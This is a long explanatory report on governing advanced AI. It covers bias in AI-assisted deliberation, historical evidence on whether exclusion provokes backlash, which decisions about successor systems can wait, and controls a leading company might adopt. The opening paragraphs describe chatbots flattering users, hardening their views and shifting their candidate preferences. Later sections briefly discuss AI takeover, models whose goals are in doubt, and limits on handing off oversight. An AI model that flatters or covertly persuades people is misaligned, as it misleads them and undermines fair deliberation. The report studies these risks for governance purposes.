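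Such influence can be unintentional. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that AI summaries tend to leave out minority views and depend on the order in which the model reads the contributions. Models also tend to flatter the people they talk to. In experiments, flattering chatbots made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them, and people thought a chatbot was biased when it disagreed with them but not when it agreed. Participants would therefore be poor judges of whether the tool was treating them fairly. Deliberate persuasion also works, since conversations with AI have changed people's preferences between candidates.

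Several safeguards would add little time. A court or an electoral commission could run the tools instead of a company. Organisers could use open-source software, as Polis does for grouping opinions, so that outsiders can check how it works. They could publish the participants' own words next to the AI's summary and let participants reject it. They could also use an older, well-tested model, because a new one might be the system whose goals are in doubt.

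Running the same discussion through models from competing companies would expose a bias that only one of them had, but it would be less useful for finding biases they share. On Habermolt, agents that users ran on other software, probably with a wider range of models, were as similar to each other as the website's own agents. A better check would be to have a new panel of citizens discuss the same question for a weekend without AI and compare its conclusions with those of the panel that used AI.

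## Whether exclusion leads to backlash, defection and conflict

The practical case for broad consent rests on the prediction that people left out of a decision will undo it. To do so, they have to act on their disapproval by resigning, suing, leaking secrets, voting a government out or going to war, and those in charge have to change course as a result. Nobody can yet test this prediction on successor AI systems, and the closest large body of evidence concerns constitutions. Like an alignment target, a constitution can settle for a long time who may give orders, and countries have written enough of them, in enough different ways, for researchers to compare the results.

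### Constitutions written with and without the public

In *When Talk Trumps Text*, Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015) studied 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. They scored the drafting, debate and ratification of each constitution, giving a stage 0 if a ruler or party controlled it, 1 for something in between and 2 if the public had real influence, for a total of 0 to 6. They compared these scores with each country's later rating on Polity, which runs from −10 for complete autocracy to +10 for full democracy.

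Each extra point of participation was associated with a democracy rating about 1.2 points higher over the next three years and 1.7 points higher in years four to six. These estimates control for wealth, population, foreign aid, ethnic diversity and how democratic the country was beforehand. On the lower estimate, a process open at every stage would leave a country about 7 points more democratic than one closed at every stage. Most of the effect came from participation in drafting, and letting people vote on a finished text made little reliable difference. If the same holds for AI, a company that wrote an alignment target in private and then asked the public to approve it would gain little. But only 17 of the constitutions had an open drafting stage, and missing data limited the main calculations to at most 78 constitutions.

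Countries already on their way to democracy may also find participation easier. Eisenstadt and colleagues reply that most of the open processes began in undemocratic countries. Only 40% of these countries had a Polity rating above zero beforehand, and 80% did afterwards. As a further check, they used major national strikes in the preceding three years, on the assumption that strikes affect how a country writes its constitution but don't otherwise affect its democracy. The estimated effect of participation was similar. But a general strike can frighten a government into holding free elections whoever drafts the constitution, which weakens this check. Rulers may also let the public draft because they are already too weak to refuse.

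Saati (2015), in *Public participation in constitution building*, found no such benefit. She compared 20 countries where the public took part with 28 where only politicians and lawyers did, using Freedom House ratings of political rights and civil liberties, which run from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free).

| Average rating | Five years before | First election after | Second election after |
|---|---|---|---|
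| Public took part | 5.1 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Public took no part | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Ratings improved in 15 of the 20 participatory cases (75%) and 19 of the 28 closed ones (68%), a gap that chance could easily produce. Giving the public real influence didn't clearly help either. The average rating improved by about 1.4 points in Afghanistan, Iraq, Kosovo and Nigeria, where participation was only a formality, and by 1 point in the four countries that gave the public the most influence. Uganda spent seven years on its constitution and put much effort into preparing people to take part, but it was less free by its second election than before the process began.

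Saati's comparison doesn't adjust for wealth or earlier violence, and a country near the bottom of a freedom scale has more room to rise, so it doesn't refute the larger study. But freedom increased after two-thirds of the closed processes, which is some evidence against the view that exclusion usually leads to failure.

### Ordinary citizens or rival politicians

The results may differ because "participation" covers people with very different amounts of power. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, argue that a new constitution strengthens liberal democracy when political leaders with different supporters have to agree on it, and that direct popular involvement isn't necessary. Their difference-in-differences design compares changes over time in countries that wrote their constitutions in different ways. This removes the influence of a country's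 fixed features, such as its geography, but not of a crisis that changes both its politics and its constitution.

*Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018), a working paper from the same project, describes data on 131 constitutions from 1900 to 2015, following each country from ten years before the process to ten years after. In 54% of cases, at least two independent parties or groups had to cooperate to pass the text. Governments consulted citizens in 35% of cases and held referendums in 37%, but they were no more likely to do either when rival parties shared control. For example, Chile's rulers in 1980 and Turkey's in 1982 asked for public approval but kept the drafting to themselves.

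Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer expect the benefit to be largest in the early years, when the opposition is still strong enough to defend the bargain, because a party that later becomes dominant can break it. *Constitution Making and Liberal Democracy* accepts that direct participation may be desirable in itself, but argues that only cooperation among elected representatives is likely to improve liberal democracy. In a later article with Maboudi, *Being There Is Half the Battle*, Eisenstadt also puts more weight on which groups are present. Colombia in 1991 and Tunisia in 2014 became more democratic after including a wide range of groups, even though few ordinary citizens took part.

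If this is right, a company worried that its decision will be overturned should seek agreement from opposition parties, competitors and foreign governments before it convenes a citizens' assembly. The assembly's members, a hundred people drawn by lot, have no votes in Congress and cannot stop a later government from ignoring them.

### Whether exclusion leads to war

Jennifer Widner's *Constitution Writing in Post-Conflict Settings* comes closer to testing the prediction of conflict, because it measures violence rather than democracy. It covers 195 cases of constitution-writing between 1975 and 2002 and compares average violence in the five years before ratification with the five years after. Before adjustment for other factors, violence in the best-documented cases fell after about 43% of constitutions written by elected bodies, but only 24% of those written by bodies the executive had appointed.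 In Africa, more representative bodies still had an advantage after adjustment for income, ethnic diversity and earlier violence. In Europe there was no clear effect, and consulting the public made no detectable difference overall.

Widner found no link between representative procedures and success in countries that had just been through civil wars. She writes that, on this evidence, one might say "the choice of procedure does not really matter much", though representative bodies may help where violence is fairly low. She explains that the question is hard to answer because violence tends to fall once the parties agree on any constitution at all, and a repressive government can suppress violence for five years. Colonial history or a weak state may also affect both how a country writes its constitution and how violent it is.

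A more open process can also make violence worse. Delegates find it harder to compromise when they are performing for an audience, and they may face reprisals if they vote publicly. Widner therefore sees a case for closed sessions and secret ballots after a war. A US–China negotiation over AI might need the same protections.

The length of the process may matter too. In a briefing for the German Development Institute (DIE, 2019), Charlotte Fiedler examined 236 periods after internal conflicts between 1946 and 2010. In 62 of them, the country wrote a new constitution, and those countries were less likely to return to conflict. The risk was lower when drafting took longer, while processes of only a couple of months seemed to make no difference. Fiedler's explanation is that former enemies learn to trust each other by bargaining, which takes time.

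This is discouraging for a one-month AI convention. But a country can spend three years drafting only if war doesn't interrupt the work, so peace may partly explain the long processes. Fiedler did not test whether public participation made a difference.

### Experiments on fair procedure

Assigning decision procedures at random largely removes the problem that peaceful groups choose more open ones. The economist Benjamin Olken did this in a study published in 2010, in 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing local development projects. In some villages everyone could vote, while in others a meeting of representatives decided. The two methods led to fairly similar projects, but villagers who could vote were much more satisfied and said they were more willing to contribute.

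Being satisfied with a decision does not necessarily change how people behave. In a 2010 study, the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman tested behaviour with a laboratory game in which players could cooperate or act selfishly. Groups voted on whether to change the payoffs to make cooperation more attractive, but sometimes a computer overrode the vote and decided at random. The same change produced more cooperation when the players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, even among players who had voted the same way. People seem to follow a rule more willingly because they helped to make it.

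People may also value having a say even when it changes nothing. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students had to meet a work target. Students who gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target judged the procedure fairest, but those who could speak only after hearing the final target still thought it fairer than students who never spoke did. It would still be risky for a company to hold a consultation it intended to ignore, because the experiment was short, whereas employees would have years in which they could leak the company's real plans.

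*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, 2019) reports many experiments with both imaginary and real decisions. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the outcome mattered far more. Someone who is terrified of superintelligence may therefore resist a fair decision to build it and welcome an executive order to stop. The experiments are good evidence that procedure affects people's reactions, but their stakes were far lower, so they can't show that exclusion would provoke a revolt.

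### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build the atomic bomb employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Very few of them knew what they were making, and most members of Congress did not know either. If exclusion reliably caused defection, the project should have had many defections.

Some scientists who knew about the bomb objected. The physicist James Franck had joined the project on condition that he could give his views on using the bomb to a top policymaker. In June 1945, he and six colleagues in Chicago wrote what became known as the Franck Report. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of foreign representatives. Within days, four senior scientists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied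 that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

In July 1945, the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists. Only 15% wanted the armed forces to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. Seventy scientists signed the physicist Leo Szilard's petition to President Truman, which probably never reached him. The scientists did not walk out, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany was not close to a bomb, but hardly anyone else resigned on moral grounds.

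The scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak publicly, though by then it was too late to affect the decision that had troubled them most. In October 1945, the War Department tried to rush through Congress a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in controlling atomic energy. Scientists who had no part in drafting it organised, lobbied and helped defeat it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge instead. This is a fairly clear case of exclusion followed by effective backlash, though the scientists also objected to military control itself.

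In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb before it was ready, hoping that early openness would make international control possible. In September the two leaders rejected the idea and agreed to have someone check whether Bohr was leaking information. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies. He greatly expanded his own programme after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

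The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, doubts that telling Stalin about the bomb would have done much to prevent the arms race, because Stalin would still have wanted one of his own. An American monopoly would have threatened Soviet power even if Roosevelt had been frank about it. Bohr's proposal might have worked, but only if openness had led to real joint control, and nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted inspectors.

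Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, defected in October 1944, aged 19, when he contacted Soviet agents in New York. He later passed them information about the design of the plutonium bomb. In the 1990s he explained that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, especially if a postwar depression made the country aggressive. He also admitted that he had been immature and much too sure of himself.

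The reason Hall gave for spying concerned who would have the bomb, not his own lack of a say. He would still have had that reason if the public had voted to keep the American monopoly, but international control might have removed it. Klaus Fuchs, who passed on even more, was a committed communist and had begun spying in Britain before he went to Los Alamos. Exclusion is therefore a poor explanation for why these two men became spies.

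Their actions still show that a few defectors can shorten a lead. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The United States had a four-year lead and could absorb that loss, but an AI company with a three-month lead could not. Consulting the staff might not have stopped Hall, so such a company would need good security as well as its employees' trust.

### Five days at OpenAI

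On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had told almost nobody in advance. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, found out only shortly before the public did. Staff asked for an explanation and got few details.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman a new research group and said it would have jobs for OpenAI employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

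A small group made a sudden decision, and the people left out reversed it in five days. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, partly supports this reading. It found that the board had acted within its authority but hastily, without warning the people most affected, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. It also found that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because it was concerned about the safety or pace of OpenAI's work.

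But employees had other reasons to react. Many admired Altman, and his dismissal put at risk an upcoming sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Microsoft's offer then made it much easier to leave. A later episode suggests that these reasons mattered a great deal. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products, and OpenAI broke up the alignment team he had helped to lead. Some colleagues also left, but there was no threat of mass resignation. Outsiders had no more say in that decision than in Altman's dismissal, but this time staff had less money at stake and no rival had offered to hire them all.

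Consultation might not have saved the board's decision either. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had kept its plans quiet because it expected Altman to do everything he could to stop it. If the board had consulted the staff, it might never have dismissed him. This is an uncomfortable precedent for a board trying to halt a dangerous project, because the employees who could block a halt may also own shares that would lose value.

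The outcome shows that a company cannot carry out a decision if nearly all the people who do the work refuse to go along with it. It wasn't a victory for inclusion in any broader sense, because it restored one executive and replaced most of a small board, and the public took no part.

### Ethics staff who lose the argument

Most dissent inside AI companies is much less effective. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared ethics oversight of AI work at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. All four published principles and set up formal structures, but their ethics staff often had only an advisory role. As competition increased, ethics reviews were given less time and had less influence. Google, for example, left its public commitments in place but dismissed the prominent ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

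The study can't show how much of this was due to competition. Frimpong relied on public documents and coded them alone. He also chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had disputes over AI ethics, so the study has no calmer companies for comparison. The evidence of conflict at Microsoft was thin. Even so, the cases count against the prediction of backlash, because the staff who lost influence mostly failed to regain it.

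Google's employees did win one important dispute. In 2018, thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a military contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its principles in February 2025.

### Public opinion in 2026

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI among Americans in each (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). It also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Across countries,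 Ipsos found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America (*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*).

These polls show that politicians could find support for a slowdown, but they don't show that people object to being left out. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and be happy for a few officials to stop it. A large majority also doesn't guarantee action. In 2013, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, yet a bill to extend the checks got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Opponents cared more and were better organised, and AI companies could have the same advantage.

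Local opposition has had more effect. According to the research group Data Center Watch, it blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data-centre projects between May 2023 and March 2025. Residents usually complained about noise, water and electricity bills, and they could act through planning boards and courts. Although their success is good evidence that public resistance can slow AI companies, it gives little reason to expect people to resist because they weren't consulted about an alignment target.

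The reaction to a leaked bill is more relevant to that question. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

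Here criticism did lead quickly to action. But promising to revise a draft is a far smaller concession for a company than halting a training run, and most of the reported objections concerned the bill's content. Suspicion of its authorship also predated the leak. A month earlier, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, had argued against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that when Amodei published his proposals in November, they met with a "chilly reception" outside the company. If secrecy had been the main problem, publishing the proposals should have helped more.

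### Narrow decisions that people accepted

In May 2020, the British government put Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, in charge of a small taskforce to obtain Covid-19 vaccines. It chose several vaccines and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which would work. The public had no say in the choice, and critics complained about how Bingham got the job. By the end of 2021, about nine in ten people aged 12 and over had received a first dose.

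Compulsion was less popular. In January 2022, ministers abandoned a rule requiring health-service staff in England to get vaccinated, shortly before it was due to take effect. They said the Omicron variant was milder, but the service also risked losing tens of thousands of workers. People may accept a decision made by a few more easily when they can refuse what it offers, as they can with a vaccine or a chatbot, but they couldn't opt out of living in a world with superintelligence.

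Independent central banks leave important economic decisions to a few unelected officials, and they can keep this power despite a great deal of public anger. Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, found that the share of respondents who trusted the European Central Bank fell from about half before the 2008 financial crisis to about a third by 2014. Protesters fought with police near the bank's headquarters in 2015. Governments still did not reduce its independence.

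The bank's survival is strong evidence that a narrow decision can last despite disapproval. It doesn't do much to show that Europeans consented to the decision, because changing the treaty that protects the bank required every member state to agree.

### Open processes that failed

Iceland tried to write a constitution with unusually broad participation after its banks collapsed in 2008. About 950 people, most of them chosen at random, met for a day in 2010 to discuss the country's values. A council of 25 citizens, none of them members of parliament, then drafted a text in four months and took comments on social media. In October 2012, two-thirds of voters in a non-binding referendum wanted parliament to base a new constitution on the draft. Parliament never adopted it. Many of its members had been against the process from the start, and opposition parties won the election the following spring.

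Chile's convention had more formal power. After mass protests in 2019, 78% of voters voted for a new constitution, and in 2021 they elected 155 people to write it. Half the seats were for women and 17 were for indigenous peoples, and many of the winners belonged to no party. The main right-wing alliance won less than the third of the seats it needed to block proposals, so the majority could ignore it. In September 2022, 62% of voters rejected the draft. Voters then elected a new council in which the right had a large majority. It wrote a much more conservative text, and about 56% rejected that as well.

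Welp's *Three Fallacies Undermining Participatory Constitution Making* warns against assuming that direct participation automatically makes up for a lack of legitimacy. Iceland and Chile support this warning in different ways. Icelandic voters supported their draft constitution, but politicians who had not written it did not enact it. Chilean voters had a real veto and used it twice, so the process worked in that sense, even though it produced no new constitution. Neither country had secured agreement between its main political rivals.

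When constitutional reform failed in Iceland and Chile, the old constitutions stayed in force, which gave people time to argue and try again. If a convention on successor AI systems failed, companies might be free to keep building them. Its organisers would therefore need a fallback like the one in South Africa's interim constitution.

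## Which decisions can wait and which cannot

A company has to secure a model's weights on the day it finishes training, while nobody needs to settle this year who will own distant galaxies. Most decisions about successor systems fall in between. A test can help separate the decisions that need an answer now from those that can wait for a broad process.

### Leaving problems to later AI

One argument for waiting is that the first superintelligence, if aligned, could solve the remaining problems better than people can today, and if misaligned, would take over and make every other decision irrelevant. On this view, people should work on alignment now and leave other decisions for later.

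In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. Searching by hand for new drugs has limited value if AI will soon search much faster. Nanotechnology will probably come late enough that it can wait too, though they would still like a few people to study it. But they describe two conditions under which a problem can't wait.

A problem may arise before AI is good enough to help with it. For example, AI might disrupt public debate with persuasive falsehoods before anyone can use it to limit the damage. A group might also use AI of intermediate ability to seize a government or an AI company. A more capable system could not restore the balance of power later, because the group would control that system too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since seizing power is easier when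 AI is helping people who already have some.

Alternatively, the chance to solve a problem may close well before the problem arrives. One reason is that early decisions set precedents. Early choices about protocols and legal liability still shape the internet, and states are now setting norms for autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

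Time lags are another reason some decisions cannot wait. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials take years to learn a subject. If AI compressed a century of technological change into a decade, people would have about as little time to respond as if they had lived through a normal century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Terms of office also last for years, so voters and company boards may already be choosing the people who will be in charge during an intelligence explosion. And the clearer it becomes who is likely to win a race, the less reason that party has to share power.

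### How much to postpone

In February 2026, a group of AI strategy researchers argued that their field should postpone more of its work, because it has more open questions than people to study them and AI will eventually multiply its capacity for research. They imagine an early period that ends a month or two after this capacity reaches 100 times today's level. They guess that this might take five years, or anywhere from one and a half to fifteen.

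If AI will soon redo today's research, that research is useful mainly for decisions people face before then. The group would therefore study which checks on power will stop working once AI has a large role in society, and which early actions will be hard to reverse. They would postpone most work on laws for living alongside superintelligence and on how to divide up galaxies. They would assume that any late-stage question can wait unless someone shows otherwise, but would still do a little work on it in case they are wrong.

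One reader replied that uncertainty weakens this advice. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will add almost nothing. Today's work then loses about half its value on average, because it is worth almost nothing if AI helps and keeps its full value if AI doesn't. A researcher should still choose the best late-stage question if it is more than twice as valuable to study as the best early-stage one, which it may well be. At a 90% chance of help, today's work would keep only a tenth of its value, but the reader thinks the chance is rarely that high. AI might become good at engineering long before philosophy, or the company with the best AI might not use it on these questions.

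The same reasoning suggests how a field should divide its researchers among equally important questions. If every doubling of the work on a question brings the same benefit, the value of adding a researcher is proportional to the chance that people will need today's work on that question, divided by the number of researchers already working on it. The best division makes this value equal for every question, so the number of researchers on each should be proportional to that chance. If the chances for three questions are 100%, 50% and 10%, a field with 16 researchers should assign 10 to the first, 5 to the second and 1 to the third.

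A defender of postponement answered that a chance above 90% is reasonable for some questions. People living before the Industrial Revolution could have safely predicted that humanity would get much better at thinking about space before anyone went to the moon. The defender also doubted that a simple discount is right. If today's work matters only in futures where AI help comes too late, researchers should ask what would be most useful in those futures, which may be worse than average and either easier or harder to influence.

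### From research to decisions

The debate is about research, and only part of it applies to decisions. One idea that does apply is discounting the value of early work by the chance that it will be replaced before it has any effect. If a broad assembly has a 50% chance of replacing a hasty rule before then, making that rule now is worth about half what it would be otherwise.

If officials postpone a decision, it may be made by default, while a postponed research question usually stays open. For example, if no law specifies who may direct military AI, the head of government will probably direct it through the ordinary chain of command. An early decision can also do lasting harm because people who gain from it will defend it, whereas early research seldom does much harm because better research can replace it.

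AI might also produce a hundred times as much analysis without giving anyone more authority to act on it, so a minister who waits for better advice may get it and still have no mandate. Some preparation is also physical. Another reader of the February argument mentioned defences against engineered diseases, which people have to build and install however good the planning is.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these differences affect timing. Suppose a hasty decision now is worth 60 points, a well-considered decision later is worth 90, and the default if nobody ever decides is worth 20. If there is a 50% chance that the opportunity for a well-considered decision survives, waiting is worth 55, so deciding now is better. Waiting becomes better once that chance exceeds about 57%. If the hasty decision is provisional, and a broader body has a 50% chance of replacing it with a well-considered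 one, deciding now is worth 75.

### The questions in the test

The table adds five questions to MacAskill and Moorhouse's two conditions. It lists urgency and the need for broad participation separately because a decision can have both.

| Question | What the answer helps to determine |
|---|---|
| Will the problem arise before good AI help exists? | When to decide |
| Will the chance to solve it close first? | When to decide |
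| What happens if nobody decides? | When to decide |
| Could a later body reverse the decision? | How much to settle now |
| How many people does it affect, and can they opt out? | Who should decide |
| Does it turn on values or on facts? | Who should decide |
| Would open discussion itself do harm? | How much to publish |

Some decisions are physically hard to reverse. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* looks for effects that depend on the course history takes and last about as long as extinction would. In a possible example from Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the first owners of a star system could keep it indefinitely if defending it is much easier than attacking it. Even if they later sold or gave away some systems, the final distribution would still depend heavily on who started with what. Other decisions are permanent because the only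 people able to reverse them don't want to, as when a group has seized a government.

People can sometimes make a decision easier to reverse. *AI 2040*, for example, places data centres within a rival's reach. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo suggests that the United States and China could hold kill switches over each other's new centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war.

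*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger if the decision affects third parties, if they can't reasonably opt out, and if the effects are large enough to justify the process. The safety threshold for releasing a more capable model may meet these criteria, but the choice of a new typeface for a chatbot would not.

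Ovadya and colleagues also distinguish six levels of democratic control. At level 0, a company or government decides alone. At level 1, it takes advice from a democratic process. At level 2, the result takes effect unless the company vetoes it through a procedure it set out beforehand. At level 3, the result is binding. At level 4, the company commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a certain condition arises, and at level 5, the democratic system also controls how and when these processes happen. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution reached only level 1. A company can use different levels for different decisions, and a low level is sometimes wise, because a binding process with ill-informed or unrepresentative members could commit the company to a bad decision.

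Many decisions mix questions of fact with questions of value, and separating the two makes it easier to decide who should answer each. For example, engineers can estimate a model's chance of causing a disaster, and a broader group can then decide whether that risk is acceptable.

Where the default is bad, people may be able to change it without settling the main question. For example, space would by default go to whoever arrives first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least temporarily or without widespread approval. This would leave ownership undecided and make it safer to wait.

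### What the cryptographers had to hide

The question about openness needs particular care, because the people who want to keep a secret often also judge whether secrecy is necessary. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

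*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in private talks since the summer with the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The companies said they had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, which intelligence officials feared China could steal. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

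The day before the companies' statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that discoveries that could threaten systems in use should be disclosed carefully, because people need time to assess and fix them. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because cryptography has become strong largely through open scrutiny and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her article to defend their research. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies want to keep working, so all of them have an interest in this conclusion. Her point about containment is still a good one, since the two companies discovered weaknesses separately.

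The companies had good reason to withhold a method that could help attackers. Publishing makes more sense when an attack doesn't threaten any system in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two such attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

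But the companies and the government also kept quiet for months about the fact that a problem existed. Anthropic and OpenAI have now brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. A hospital that learned of the danger in December instead of the summer lost months when it could have started its own move. Anyone who copied its encrypted records in the meantime might be able to read them later.

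Some delay was defensible, because even the news that a weakness exists gives attackers a hint. Partial disclosure can also cause alarm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

The procedure for making such decisions did not need to be secret. The danger of publishing a particular method does not justify hiding the rules that apply to all of them. Congress could have debated, without seeing any of the mathematics, whether an intelligence agency may ask companies to stop research, for how long, and who should review the request. VandeHei approves of how the government handled encryption, but he also reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime.

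### The seven decisions

The table applies the test to the decisions listed at the start.

| Decision | Can it wait? | Main reason | Who would dispute this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or halting a training run | Starting can wait, but halting a dangerous run cannot | Developers can resume a run, but they can't unlearn what a successor teaches them | Defenders of speed, who fear losing the lead |
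| Securing the model | No | Nobody can reliably recover a stolen copy, and most of the choices are technical | Supporters of open research, who would publish some of what companies protect |
| Choosing the alignment target | A final target can wait, but an interim one cannot | Training gives every model some target, and nobody knows enough to fix one forever | Defenders of broad consent, who think the interim target may decide who holds power |
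| Barring illegitimate seizures of power | No | People who stand to gain will fight the rules once they know who they are | Advocates of temporary decisions, who may want these rules to expire too |
| Granting access | Releasing weights can wait, but restricting a dangerous model cannot | A company can widen access later, but can't recall a model people have downloaded | Defenders of broad consent, who fear a monopoly on good advice |
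| Handing off | Yes, for most tasks | Evidence about safety can improve, while a full handoff may be irreversible | Defenders of speed, who think human checking wastes the lead |
| Settling long-run matters | Final terms can wait, but a bar on grabbing resources cannot | AI may give better advice later, if nobody has taken the resources by then | Defenders of broad consent, who want a bargain before anyone knows the winner |

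Rules against seizing power need to be adopted quickly and with broad support. Nearly everyone might agree to them now, so winning that support need not take long. An expiry date would be risky, because the rules could lapse just as someone became able to seize power. Legislators could review how the rules work every year without making the prohibition depend on renewal.

Kokotajlo proposes publishing the architectures and training methods that developers use in frontier training centres, while keeping the centres that serve customers private. A company could do this and still keep its weights secure. It would lose little by sharing its methods in an enforced slowdown, but in a race it might lose most of a three-month lead.

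Restricting access creates a different danger. If only a few company leaders can consult superintelligent advisers, others will find it hard to hold those leaders accountable. This is a reason to let courts, legislators and opposition parties use a powerful model on the company's own computers, without letting outsiders copy the weights.

Handoff is easier to judge one task at a time. Redwood Research describes a spectrum between treating AI systems as completely untrustworthy and deferring to them on everything. A company might defer to AI in one field that people can't easily check and keep people doing the work in others. It could let AI systems search for flaws in its safety software long before it let them choose their own overseers. In the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, decisions about handoff depend strongly on how safe the systems are at the time. A company could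 decide in advance what evidence it would need before a handoff, but it should not commit to a date.

On long-run matters, the February group would postpone most work on space governance and the welfare of AI systems, while MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the chance to influence both may close early. These positions are largely compatible if some questions in each subject are urgent and others can wait. For example, a formula for dividing galaxies can wait until AI can help with it, but an agreement not to claim them in the meantime can't, especially if states are about to write new rules for space. The February group also makes an exception for questions about timing, such as which early trends in the treatment of AI systems might be hard to reverse.

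### A rival three months behind

Suppose a company finishes a model that can do most of the work of training its successor, and its nearest rival is three months behind. That lead is near the short end of the range Greenblatt considers for a leading company acting alone. If the company's leaders aren't willing to slow down, and no government makes them, it may leave safety to a small internal team with limited computing power.

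The company can keep working with its older models while others deliberate. If it makes progress as fast as its rival, the gap stays at three months. Holding back the new model means giving up a chance to pull further ahead, but the rival would start catching up only once it had finished a similar model and put it to work. That would happen about three months later, or sooner if the rival stole the new model.

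In the first week, the company's executives and security staff have to prevent anything that would be hard to undo. They move the weights to their most secure computers and limit who can use the model. They keep the model from training its successor, because they can lift that restriction later. They also require two people to approve any sensitive instruction and keep a record for outside inspectors, so that no executive can secretly use the model for private ends. Finally, they inform the government, which can help protect the weights from foreign spies. A small group can reasonably take these steps because the steps are urgent, mostly technical and easy to relax.

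Over the rest of the quarter, someone outside the company has to decide whether the model may train its successor and under what conditions. Ideally this would be a regulator that answers to elected politicians. If none exists, the government could issue a temporary order that lapses unless Congress renews it. Specialists would test the model for four weeks. A citizens' panel would then spend four weeks considering how much risk is acceptable and what the interim target should be, and the regulator would take two weeks to decide. This would leave about three of the quarter's thirteen weeks.

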